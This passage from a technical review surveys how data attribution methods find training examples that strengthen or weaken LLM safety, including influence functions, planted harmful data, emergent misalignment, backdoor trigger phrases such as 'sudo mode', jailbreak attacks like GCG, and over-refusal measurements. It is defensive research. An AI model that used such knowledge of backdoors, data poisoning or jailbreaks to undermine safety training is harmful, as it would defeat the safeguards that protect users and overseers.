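For a change of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05 points, which requires 720,000 prompts per model. Even then, the developer would detect a true change of 0.1 points only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1.4 million prompts per model.

Most examples probably have smaller effects than that. The average example in the earlier hypothetical dataset of 10,000 is worth 0.008 percentage points, and the same calculation for an effect of that size gives over 110 million prompts. With a more typical test of 200 prompts per model, the standard error is 3 points.

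Testing both models on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed, because those that get the same verdict from both models cancel out. If the verdicts differ on a share q of the prompts, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 4,000,000 × q prompts. Testing each model on independent prompts is equivalent to q = 18%, which again gives 720,000. If the verdicts differ on 1% of prompts, 40,000 are enough.

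Retraining noise limits this saving. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds will answer some prompts differently, and so will one model sampled twice. The developer can remove the differences due to sampling by always taking the most likely next token, but the test is then less informative about a deployed model that samples its answers.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation in safety between training runs. If the attack success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, detecting a change of 0.1 points would take 800 training runs with the example and 800 without it, even with unlimited prompts. Using the same seeds for both sets may reduce this number, since any effect that a seed has on both models cancels out. But removing an example can also change what the model sees at every later step, so runs with the same seed may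 still diverge.

Groups of examples are much easier to test than single examples. If a developer removes 100 average examples at once and their effects add up to 0.8 points, about 13 training runs with the examples and 13 without them are enough under the same assumptions.

### From small models to large ones

Repeating training hundreds of times is realistic only for small models, so it matters whether their results carry over to large ones, which may not be equally noisy. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds differ. Predictions agreed more for frequent words than for rare ones. They first converged and then diverged sharply, and later in training they slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Noise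 measured on a small model may therefore overstate the noise in a large one, although the study did not examine fine-tuning from a shared starting model.

Another question is whether changes to the data affect small and large models in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions and measured their losses on six test datasets. Six of the distributions came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and four came from automatic selection methods.

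Mostly the same training distributions gave lower losses in models with 57 million parameters as in models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. (An appendix gives the smaller size as about 80 million and the compute gap as 85 times.) The small models' losses tracked those of the large models even on two multiple-choice tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

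The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, agreed well with the largest on four of the six test datasets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions. On individual test items, the 57-million-parameter models matched the large ones for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, but less consistently for SQuAD. By analogy, a small model might predict a large one's average attack success well without reliably predicting its response to a particular kind of attack.

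Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK attribution scores with image classifiers of different sizes and used the scores to predict the outputs of the largest. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller. Scores from small networks were therefore almost as good as scores from large ones, but both were weak predictors.

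Scores from the small and large networks can have similar LDS values without ranking the same examples highly. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of 0.2 with the same target, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.92 to 1, so in principle the two networks' scores could be accurate for different examples.

Scores from small language models were still useful for choosing pretraining data in bulk. Khaddaj and colleagues used models with at least 125 million parameters to select training sets, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on each set. Every set gave much better results on two language tests than random data did. The benefit began to shrink once the scoring model used about a quarter of the large model's compute.

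Models can agree about whole datasets and still disagree about single examples, because replacing Wikipedia with computer code changes a model's losses far more than removing one text does. A developer could reasonably use a small model to compare two suppliers of red-team prompts, each with thousands of examples, and then confirm the result with a few runs of the large model. The evidence for using a small model to decide which refusals to keep is much weaker. Luo and colleagues' rankings from models of one and seven billion parameters shared fewer than half of their top examples, even though these models were much closer in size than most of those compared above.

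## Tests with harmful examples planted in the training data

Retraining a large model to measure the effects of single examples takes too much compute, so many researchers test attribution methods on data where they already know which examples are harmful. They mix a few harmful examples, usually harmful requests paired with responses that comply, into harmless data. After fine-tuning a model on the mixture, they rank all the training examples by their estimated effect on the model's harmful answers and count how many of the planted ones are at the top.

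These tests give only indirect evidence about red-team examples, because finding the examples that damage a model's safety is a different task from finding which of several hundred sound refusals improve it. Examples are also labeled "harmful" because of where they came from, not because of their effect on the model. If 20 planted examples all teach the model to comply, removing one may change nothing, yet the test counts all 20 as influential.

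### Influence functions against representation similarity

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took 20 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection and had a small model without safety training write compliant answers. They mixed these examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions and fine-tuned two chat models on the mixtures. With 230 harmless instructions in the mix, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B still rose from 0.24% to 90.48%. Harmless instructions alone raised it to 0.48%.

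The study tested a plain gradient product and two influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf, which estimate the inverse curvature in different ways. It measured them against representation similarity, which compares the model's final-layer activations at the last token of two texts. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked training example was harmful, for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | 20 harmless | 60 harmless | 230 harmless |
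|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 8% |

With 230 harmless examples, two of the gradient methods did far worse than chance because they favoured harmless examples. A likely cause is that a few of these had unusually long gradients. For a request about insider trading, the gradient product and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression first, while representation similarity ranked instructions for identity theft first.

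Representation similarity was less accurate further down the ranking. With 230 harmless examples, only about half of its top 20 were harmful for Llama-2-7B, and about three of the 20 for Mistral-7B. Deleting the top 20 would have left at least half of the harmful data in place.

On arithmetic problems built from ten templates, the influence methods matched test problems to training problems from the same template at least 94% of the time. They did much worse with backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that switch a model from refusing to complying. With five such phrases in the data, the influence methods found a training example with the right phrase for 16% to 43% of test prompts. Representation similarity found one for 96% to 100% of prompts, but a simple text search for the phrase would have found one for all of them.

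### Three explanations for the poor results

Li, Zhao and colleagues first blame approximation error. The curvature matrix H of a fine-tuned model has low rank, so the loss is flat in most directions. They argue that the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is therefore close to I/λ, which would reduce an influence function to a gradient product. But their argument holds only if the curvature is also small compared with λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the curvature is 10 in one direction and zero in all others. In the curved direction, the damped inverse is about 0.1, while I/λ gives 10. That direction matters most, because the training examples create the curvature and their gradients lie mainly where it is high.

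The explanation fits LiSSA, which usually scored about the same as the gradient product, perhaps because it ran for only ten iterations. It fits DataInf less well, because with 60 harmless examples DataInf scored 23 points higher than the gradient product on Llama-2-7B and 27 points lower on Mistral-7B. A better curvature estimate might have helped, but the experiment did not include one.

The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The influence methods fluctuated in accuracy from checkpoint to checkpoint, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. This is consistent with Bae and colleagues' finding that lack of convergence is a major reason influence estimates differ from the results of retraining. But too much training could also make the estimates inaccurate, because a model that has memorised an example has almost no gradient on it, and training allowed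 up to 50 passes through at most 250 examples.

Their third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data changed the attack success rate by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data changed it by 90.71. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because their predictions depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its length.

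### Half-misaligned datasets

Kowal and colleagues checked their rankings by retraining models. They used four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were sound and half were misaligned, such as one telling a diabetic to skip insulin doses. Training on narrow data like this can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, and another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. They then removed examples from the top or the bottom of each ranking and trained again.

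Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. On the code dataset, training on the full data produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a selected subset produced a score about ten times as high. Part of this increase is probably because half of the full dataset is sound, while a well-chosen subset may contain only misaligned examples. But the misaligned examples also differed in strength, and a yes-or-no label can't show that difference.

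Concept Influence, which targets an internal direction for the trait instead of a particular answer, beat standard influence functions across the datasets and traits. One model's answer, which recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, suggests why. Standard influence functions traced it to themes including legal terms and tax relief, while the themes from Concept Influence included criminality and conspiracy theories. Removing all the training data on the top-ranked themes also changed the evil score more when the themes came from Concept Influence.

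The scores that need less compute did well when the training data and the test covered similar subjects. Projection Difference, which compares the training response with the model's usual one, was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets. The Vector Filter, a plain probe score, worked well for Llama. On the mathematics dataset, however, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made Qwen more "evil", because it scores examples by their resemblance to the trait and a wrong sum does not look evil.

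The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. About 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score but an evil score of 0.8.

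Training on less data might also have kept the evil score close to its starting value, regardless of which examples the developer chose. The fair comparison is therefore a model trained on a random 5% of the data, but the discussion of the results does not mention one.

### Rare harmful examples among refusals

A developer is more likely to face a few bad examples among thousands than a dataset that is half misaligned. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted 97 harmful examples from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, among 41,573 harmless ones and 127 refusals of harmful requests. Their method, DABUF, scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of some known harmful examples.

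The tests measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It is 1 if every harmful example ranks above every harmless one, and for a random ranking it is about the harmful share of the data, here 0.002. DABUF reached 0.52 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.45 for Wildguard, the best of the moderation classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text. In a second test, with 65 planted examples from XSTest-Response, Wildguard scored 0.86 and DABUF 0.74.

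DABUF has the advantage of starting with known harmful examples. To find them, the researchers propose screening the training data with a classifier and checking fewer than 200 candidates by hand. When they used the model's own harmful answers as the target instead, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.52 to 0.05. A long harmful answer is mostly ordinary words, and the gradients of words such as "the" were much worse at finding harmful training data than the gradients of words such as "weapon".

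For *DATE-LM*, their benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted fewer than 100 harmful examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They then repeated the test with about 100 refusals of harmful requests added to the harmless data. The table gives the average AUPRC over three sources of harmful examples, with the attribution scores computed on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
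|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The gradient cosine did better than the gradient product, which supports the suspicion that gradient length hurt the methods in the earlier test. LESS, which also uses a cosine, performed about as well as representation similarity on the two models with about one billion parameters when the data contained no refusals.

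Adding refusals worsened the performance of every attribution method and of representation similarity but barely affected Wildguard. The refusals are also red-team examples, so they share a subject and often vocabulary with the planted examples, but they should have the opposite effect on the model. A developer who deleted the examples these methods ranked as most harmful would therefore delete some of the data that teaches the model to refuse.

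### Toxicity in ordinary web text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for toxic data that nobody had planted. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document by its average influence on a set of toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the data, starting with the highest scores, reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

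High-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words, which help a model to produce any text, toxic or not. IF-Guide therefore subtracts each document's influence on non-toxic completions. It also scores every token separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. With the sign convention used above, the score of a token is

−(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token),

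where g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and non-toxic completions. Simply picking the tokens with the highest scores still did not work. The researchers had to favour documents with many high-scoring tokens and include the neighbours of each one. They then trained a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens, which made up 2% of the data.

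For a one-billion-parameter model, IF-Guide reduced the average toxicity of the worst of 25 completions from 0.585 to 0.118. Filtering the data with a toxicity classifier reduced it only to 0.375. However, IF-Guide penalised the text it selected, whereas the text the classifier selected was only replaced with clean text, so the comparison does not show which method was better at selecting text. IF-Guide also reduced general ability more, lowering accuracy on a word-prediction test from 50.9% to 46.4%, compared with 49.1% for the classifier filter.

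A developer could score a red-team example by subtracting its influence on refusing harmless requests from its influence on refusing harmful ones. An example that only taught the model to refuse more often overall would then score close to zero.

### When the best detector is not the best filter

Similarity methods have an advantage in most planted-data tests because the harmful examples and the test prompts come from the same source. Li, Zhao and colleagues, for example, took both from AdvBench. A method can therefore do well by matching the style of the source, without measuring what the model learned from the examples. Retraining the model without the examples a method finds shows whether they affected the model's behaviour.

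The retraining tests in *DATE-LM* used the data without refusals and removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most harmful. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on each source of harmful examples.

| Examples removed | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Top 30 by representation similarity | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
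| Top 30 by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All planted examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Representation similarity was an almost perfect detector here, so nearly all of its top 30 must have been harmful. LESS was a much worse detector, yet removing the examples it chose produced safer models. The individual figures are noisy because the reference sets had only 10 to 30 prompts. On JailbreakBench, removing harmful examples chosen by representation similarity appeared to make the model more harmful, which is unlikely to be a real effect. But across three models and three sources, removing the examples LESS chose gave the lower attack success rate in all nine comparisons, including four where representation similarity had been the better detector. If the two methods were equally good filters, the chance of LESS winning all nine would be about 1 in 512.

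The same gap appears in tests on factual knowledge. One test was to find the training examples that supported a fact. With the 8B model, a plain word-overlap search found 87% of them in its top 50 results, and LESS found 4%. The researchers then retrained the model separately without each method's top ten examples. It got 39% of the facts right without the word-overlap search's examples and 29% without those from LESS. The examples LESS chose seem to have mattered more, but there was no random baseline, so some of the difference could come from general damage to the model.

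Jiao and colleagues also built a test in which word overlap is less useful for finding the source of a model's false answers. They consistently replaced some answers in the training data, such as "Italy" with "Canada". A question about where Pietro Ferrero died shares few words with a training example about the origin of a cheese, but both now have the answer "Canada". On the 8B model, representation similarity and the gradient cosine each found about 63% of the relevant examples in their top 50. After each method's top ten examples per answer were removed and the model was retrained, it still gave false answers to 20% of the test questions with representation similarity and 1% with the gradient cosine. On the smallest model, both methods left false answers on about 13% of the questions. On the largest, LESS, another gradient method, did slightly worse than representation similarity. Gradient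 methods are therefore not always better at finding the examples that cause false answers, but detection scores alone cannot show when they are.

A result from Pan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On XSTest-Response, DABUF and the classifier Llama-Guard each had 57 planted examples in their top 100. Llama-3-8B answered 1 of 20 harmful prompts when retrained without DABUF's top 100 and 10 of 20 when retrained without Llama-Guard's. DABUF may have found the more damaging harmful examples, or Llama-Guard's other 43 examples may have included more of the refusals that kept the model safe. Retraining noise could also have contributed.

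In the gender bias test, the planted examples looked almost exactly like correct ones. The researchers took 150 biographies of female physicians, changed the occupation to "nurse", and added them to 10,000 correct biographies. DABUF reached an AUPRC of 0.47 at detecting the planted examples, compared with 0.09 for a text-similarity model. Removing the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest reduced the gap between how often Llama-3-8B recognised male and female physicians from 0.16 to 0.14, whereas removing the similarity model's top 100 increased it to 0.28, even though half of those examples were biased.

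### Separating resemblance from effect

A better test would include training examples that resemble the test prompts but have little effect, and others that have an effect without resembling them. A developer measuring refusals of burglary requests could include four groups of equal size in the data.

| | Removal changes refusals | Removal changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the test prompts | The only refusals of burglary requests that use technical language | Extra copies of common burglary refusals |
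| Does not resemble them | Mathematics answers with deliberate errors | Pancake recipes |

These placements are guesses, and the developer would have to confirm them by retraining the model without each group. The extra copies and the mathematics answers matter most, because a similarity score would rank the copies too high and the mathematics answers too low. An attribution method would pass if it predicted the measured effects of removal better than similarity did. The developer should also remove random sets of the same size as a control, since any removal changes the amount of training.

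Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples, removing each group either changes the attack success rate by at least 0.8 percentage points or barely changes it, and retraining noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. By the earlier calculation, 13 runs on the full data and 13 for each removal would be enough. With four groups and one set of random removals, the total would be 78 runs, including those on the full data, or about 200 A100-hours for Llama2-7B.

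## Removing, reweighting and rewriting the highest-scoring examples

Planted examples make an attribution method easy to grade, but a developer needs scores that work on real data, where nobody knows the correct scores in advance. The most direct test is to score a real fine-tuning set, change the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. This test again needs a random baseline, in which the same change is made to an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

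Researchers have either reweighted or rewritten the selected examples. Reweighting changes how much an example counts in training. A weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 2 makes it count twice. Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces the response. An influence score predicts the effect of giving the original example slightly more or less weight, so only reweighting tests that prediction.

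### Deleting and doubling examples

Luo and colleagues compared the two on the open model OLMo2-7B. They took 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public fine-tuning mixture that already includes safety data, and used EK-FAC to rank them by their estimated effect on the log-likelihood of refusals. They selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They called the top group "helpful" and the bottom group "harmful", based on the examples' predicted effect on refusal, not their content. For each change to the data, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order.

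The table gives the resulting safety scores on the harmful prompts of WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that disguise harmful requests to get around a model's refusals. A higher score is safer, and the model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.792.

| Change to 1,600 examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
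| Double | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite towards refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite towards compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting or doubling the selected examples barely changed the score, and some of the changes were in the opposite direction from what was expected. Doubling the "helpful" examples should have made the model safer, but it lowered the score on all five of the study's benchmarks of harmful prompts. Deleting them did less damage than deleting random examples, also on all five. These differences are small and have no error bars, so they may be noise. Deleting random examples changed the WildJailbreak score by 0.029, more than twice as much as any deletion or doubling of selected examples did.

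The safety experiment was a shorter version of the study's main experiment, which used the same design to change how often four models admit that a question has no answer. In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues tracked the models throughout training. Deleting or doubling the selected examples had unstable effects and did not reliably beat the random baseline. Giving them other weights produced no consistent trend, and neither did selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Selecting more examples sometimes moved the behaviour further in the wrong direction.

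Bae and colleagues found that even accurate influence scores can poorly predict the effect of retraining, so these results do not show that EK-FAC miscalculated the scores. But the scores were of little use for choosing which data to delete, because a developer who deletes data has to retrain.

### Why rewriting has a larger effect

Luo and colleagues rewrote the selected examples by replacing each response with one of 100 stock refusals or one of 20 stock promises to comply. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.880, while rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged at 0.795. Refusals therefore had more effect on the model when paired with prompts selected by the ranking than with random prompts.

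The advantage over random selection was less consistent when the new responses promised to comply. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples lowered the score about as much as rewriting the "helpful" ones. On HarmBench, rewriting the "helpful" examples lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416, while rewriting random ones lowered it only to 0.631.

Rewriting can work where reweighting fails because it depends on a different quantity. Let z be the original example and z′ the same prompt with a new response. Replacing z with z′ deletes one example and adds another, so for a small change the influence formula predicts that f moves by

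[I_f(z′) − I_f(z)] / n.

Deleting z changes f by −I_f(z)/n, and doubling it changes f by +I_f(z)/n. Suppose the original response has a score of 2 and a refusal of the same prompt would have a score of 10. Deleting the example then changes f by −2/n, doubling it by +2/n, and replacing the response with the refusal by +8/n. If the original response has a score of −2, the replacement changes f by +12/n. Most of the effect of rewriting comes from the new response, which was never in the training set.

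Luo and colleagues checked this on the unanswerable questions by recalculating the scores with the new responses while holding the model and its curvature fixed. Scores rose for both groups, and those of the "harmful" examples rose most and changed sign, as the formula suggests they should. Ranking the examples by absolute score also found good targets for rewriting, which makes sense if the size of a score mostly reflects the prompt's relevance to the behaviour.

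However, an example's relevance is not enough to make rewriting it useful. The researchers also selected examples with a probe that measures how unanswerable a question appears to the model. Rewriting those examples as admissions of ignorance had little effect, probably because many of them already were. Similarly, replacing one burglary refusal with another would teach a model almost nothing, no matter how closely the prompt matched the test.

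The effect of rewriting an example, which the study calls leverage, therefore differs from the original example's marginal safety value. A valuable refusal can have low leverage because its response is already the desired one, while an ordinary question about locks can have high leverage despite adding little safety value as it stands. Leverage is more useful to developers for deciding which prompts need new refusals than for deciding which existing refusals to keep. It may also carry over between models, since choosing examples to rewrite by their rankings from the one-billion-parameter OLMo2 usually worked better than random selection for the three other models, two of which were from different families.

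Changing high-leverage examples can also do harm. As described earlier, rewriting the "helpful" examples towards refusal lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, a fall that Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. Rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.504.

Over-refusal may not fully explain the drop in the XSTest score, which fell to the same 0.252 when the new responses promised to comply. Training on those responses should have reduced refusals. The score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, where higher is also supposed to be better, unexpectedly rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after training towards refusal and fell to 0.288 after training towards compliance. One possible reason is that the stock promises to comply do not answer the question, so a model that imitates them is no more helpful than one that refuses. Separate counts of refusals, real answers and empty promises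 would make the scores easier to interpret.

### Filtering a tenth or a quarter of the data

Rosser and Lee deleted a much larger share of their data and reached a similar result for almost every behaviour except refusal. They took the version of OLMo-3 7B from before fine-tuning and trained a small adapter on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data. They studied seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

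For each behaviour, they ranked the documents using EK-FAC, a probe, scores based on how fine-tuning changed the model's activations, and a judge, which was a language model that read and rated each document. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random documents.

Targeted removal rarely beat random removal. Only about 0.2% of documents combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the highest-scoring 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

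Removing the documents that a probe had linked to ethical frameworks reduced the model's mentions of such frameworks, but that training run had largely failed. The model's scores on all the other behaviours were also like those of a model without any fine-tuning. A filter can therefore seem to remove a behaviour when the run has produced a worse assistant, which is a good reason to measure unrelated behaviours as well.

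Refusal was the clear exception. Removing the documents that the probe or the judge selected reduced refusals more than removing random documents did, and the probe took much less compute than the judge.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of the other behaviours in earlier training, as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. It still presented both sides of arguments and leaned liberal, but it refused no more often than before. Starting the original model's reasoning with the word "Okay" also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model in other ways, but did not increase refusals. Fine-tuning on refusals therefore seems to have taught the model something it did not already do.

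They then added the documents ranked in the top 25% for refusal to the coding problems. The model began to refuse harmful requests, and did so more often than the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. The removal test showed that refusal partly depends on the highest-ranked documents, and this test shows that such documents, together with coding problems, are enough to produce it. However, Rosser and Lee do not describe a run that added random documents instead, some of which would also have been refusals. The test also doesn't show the value of any single document, because about 6,250 were added at once.

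To check that their methods could work at all, they also built a dataset with a known cause of bad behaviour. It combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

| Selection method | Risky-finance examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
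| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Source labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did, yet the model retrained on its filtered data gave twice as many misaligned answers. EK-FAC may have missed the most damaging examples, or retraining noise may have widened the gap. Each figure comes from 800 answers, and the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is about one standard error, so sampling error alone could explain it. The probe and the judge clearly did better, but this was an easy test for them because the bad examples all shared a subject.

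The small adapter and 1% sample used in the main experiment produced a weak assistant. It gave usable answers to only 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the developers' own fine-tuned model. Some behaviours may be easier or harder to filter out with more thorough fine-tuning.

### Why deletion reduced refusals in only one study

Both studies deleted fine-tuning data for seven-billion-parameter OLMo models. Deletion reduced refusals in Rosser and Lee's study but hardly affected them in Luo and colleagues' study. Some differences between the studies explain these results better than others, but no experiment has varied the differences one at a time.

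The amount of data could explain the difference in results. Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 of 64,000 examples, while Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 or 6,250 of 25,000. This matters most if many refusals teach much the same thing. Suppose the larger dataset held 5,000 refusals and all 1,600 deleted examples were among them. The remaining 3,400 would still be several times the 500 to 1,000 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient to reduce harmful answers substantially. In the smaller dataset, 6,250 deletions might have removed nearly every refusal.

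The coding-only run fits this explanation, because refusals did not increase when the training data contained only coding problems. Luo and colleagues found some evidence against it, since they saw no trend as they increased deletions from 1.25% to 5% of the data. But they tested this on unanswerable questions, not harmful requests, and deleting 5% may still have been too little.

The selection method may also have mattered. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to choose what to delete, while Rosser and Lee got their best results with probes and judges. A judge used to find refusals will mostly select refusals. EK-FAC selects documents with large predicted effects, which can include other kinds of documents, so it may leave more of the refusals in place. Luo and colleagues found that EK-FAC did better than a probe at choosing examples to rewrite, but nobody has tested whether a probe would have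 found better examples to delete from their data.

The starting models are harder to compare. Rosser and Lee's model seems to have learned most of its refusals during fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues do not report how often OLMo2-7B refused harmful requests before fine-tuning. If it already refused many of them, deleting some refusals from the fine-tuning data would matter less. The tests also differed. Rosser and Lee asked 100 questions and rated how far the model refused and redirected the user, whereas several of Luo and colleagues' benchmarks use jailbreaks.

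The most plausible explanation is that one study deleted more examples from a smaller pool of overlapping refusals, because this accounts for both results without assuming that either study went wrong. A developer could test this by deleting 2.5%, 10% and 25% of one dataset, choosing the examples with EK-FAC, with a probe or at random. This would take 30 training runs, three for each of the nine combinations and three on the full data.

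### Removing data that resembles unsafe answers

Reddy and colleagues used attribution for the opposite purpose, to find ordinary-looking data that makes a model less safe. He, Xia and Henderson had already found that fine-tuning on a small set of harmless-looking examples can reduce a model's safety. Such examples are hard to spot by reading, so Reddy and colleagues looked for training examples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe answers.

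Reddy and colleagues first tried this on emergent misalignment, using two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both models had begun to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of the 6,000 insecure examples and of 6,000 similar secure examples. For the Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.865, where 0.5 is chance). For the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%.

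The researchers did not retrain the models without the highest-scoring code, so this is evidence that the gradients are similar but does not establish cause. The models had also trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so familiarity may explain part of the separation. A model fine-tuned on the secure code would have been a useful control.

The scores would also have been little help in screening the code before training. The AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen before the models were fine-tuned on insecure code. The signal did not transfer reliably between models either. The fine-tuned Mistral had an AUC of 0.832 when the target was Qwen's harmful answers, but the fine-tuned Qwen had only 0.247 when the target was Mistral's, so it usually ranked secure code as more harmful than insecure code.

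For their main experiment, Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 against 43,469 unsafe responses from another public dataset. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and named the remaining data SafeTulu. They trained four models on it, with three random seeds each, and compared them with models trained on the full data and on three other filtered versions. One version lacked a random 20%, and another lacked the 20% whose content a language model rated least safe. The third was filtered with the method of He and colleagues, which subtracts an example's similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers.

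The table gives the average success rates of GCG, an attack that appends optimised gibberish to a harmful request.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| LLM judge's 20% removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
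| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. It also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The attack's success rates were 3 to 6 percentage points lower than after random removal. Scores on tests of general ability changed little. This is the strongest evidence so far that using a gradient score to remove real data can improve safety, because the experiment had a random baseline and repeated runs, and the results agreed across four models.

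Reddy and colleagues also show that such scores can transfer between models. They computed all the scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet the filtered data helped models from other families and one about 13 times as large. They suggest that general unsafe behaviour leaves a signal that is more widely shared across models than the one left by the indirect link between insecure code and harmful answers.

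The gradient score's advantage over the judge depends on how much data the developer removes. On the smaller Llama model, gradient filtering worked best at 20%, and removing 40% raised the attack success rate back to 39%, slightly above the rate with the full data. The judge worked best at 10%, where the rate was 35%. Comparing the two at 20% therefore favours the gradient score, but it is still ahead when each filter removes the amount that works best for it.

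Compared with random removal, training the smaller Llama on SafeTulu lowered the success rate of GCG by 9.7 points but raised over-refusal by 5.5 points. The model refused 67.1% of harmless prompts after training on SafeTulu, 61.6% after random removal, and 70.9% after training on the full data. SafeTulu is therefore better than random removal for this model unless a developer weights over-refusal more than about 1.8 times as heavily as attack success. For Qwen, SafeTulu had lower rates of both attack success and over-refusal than random removal.

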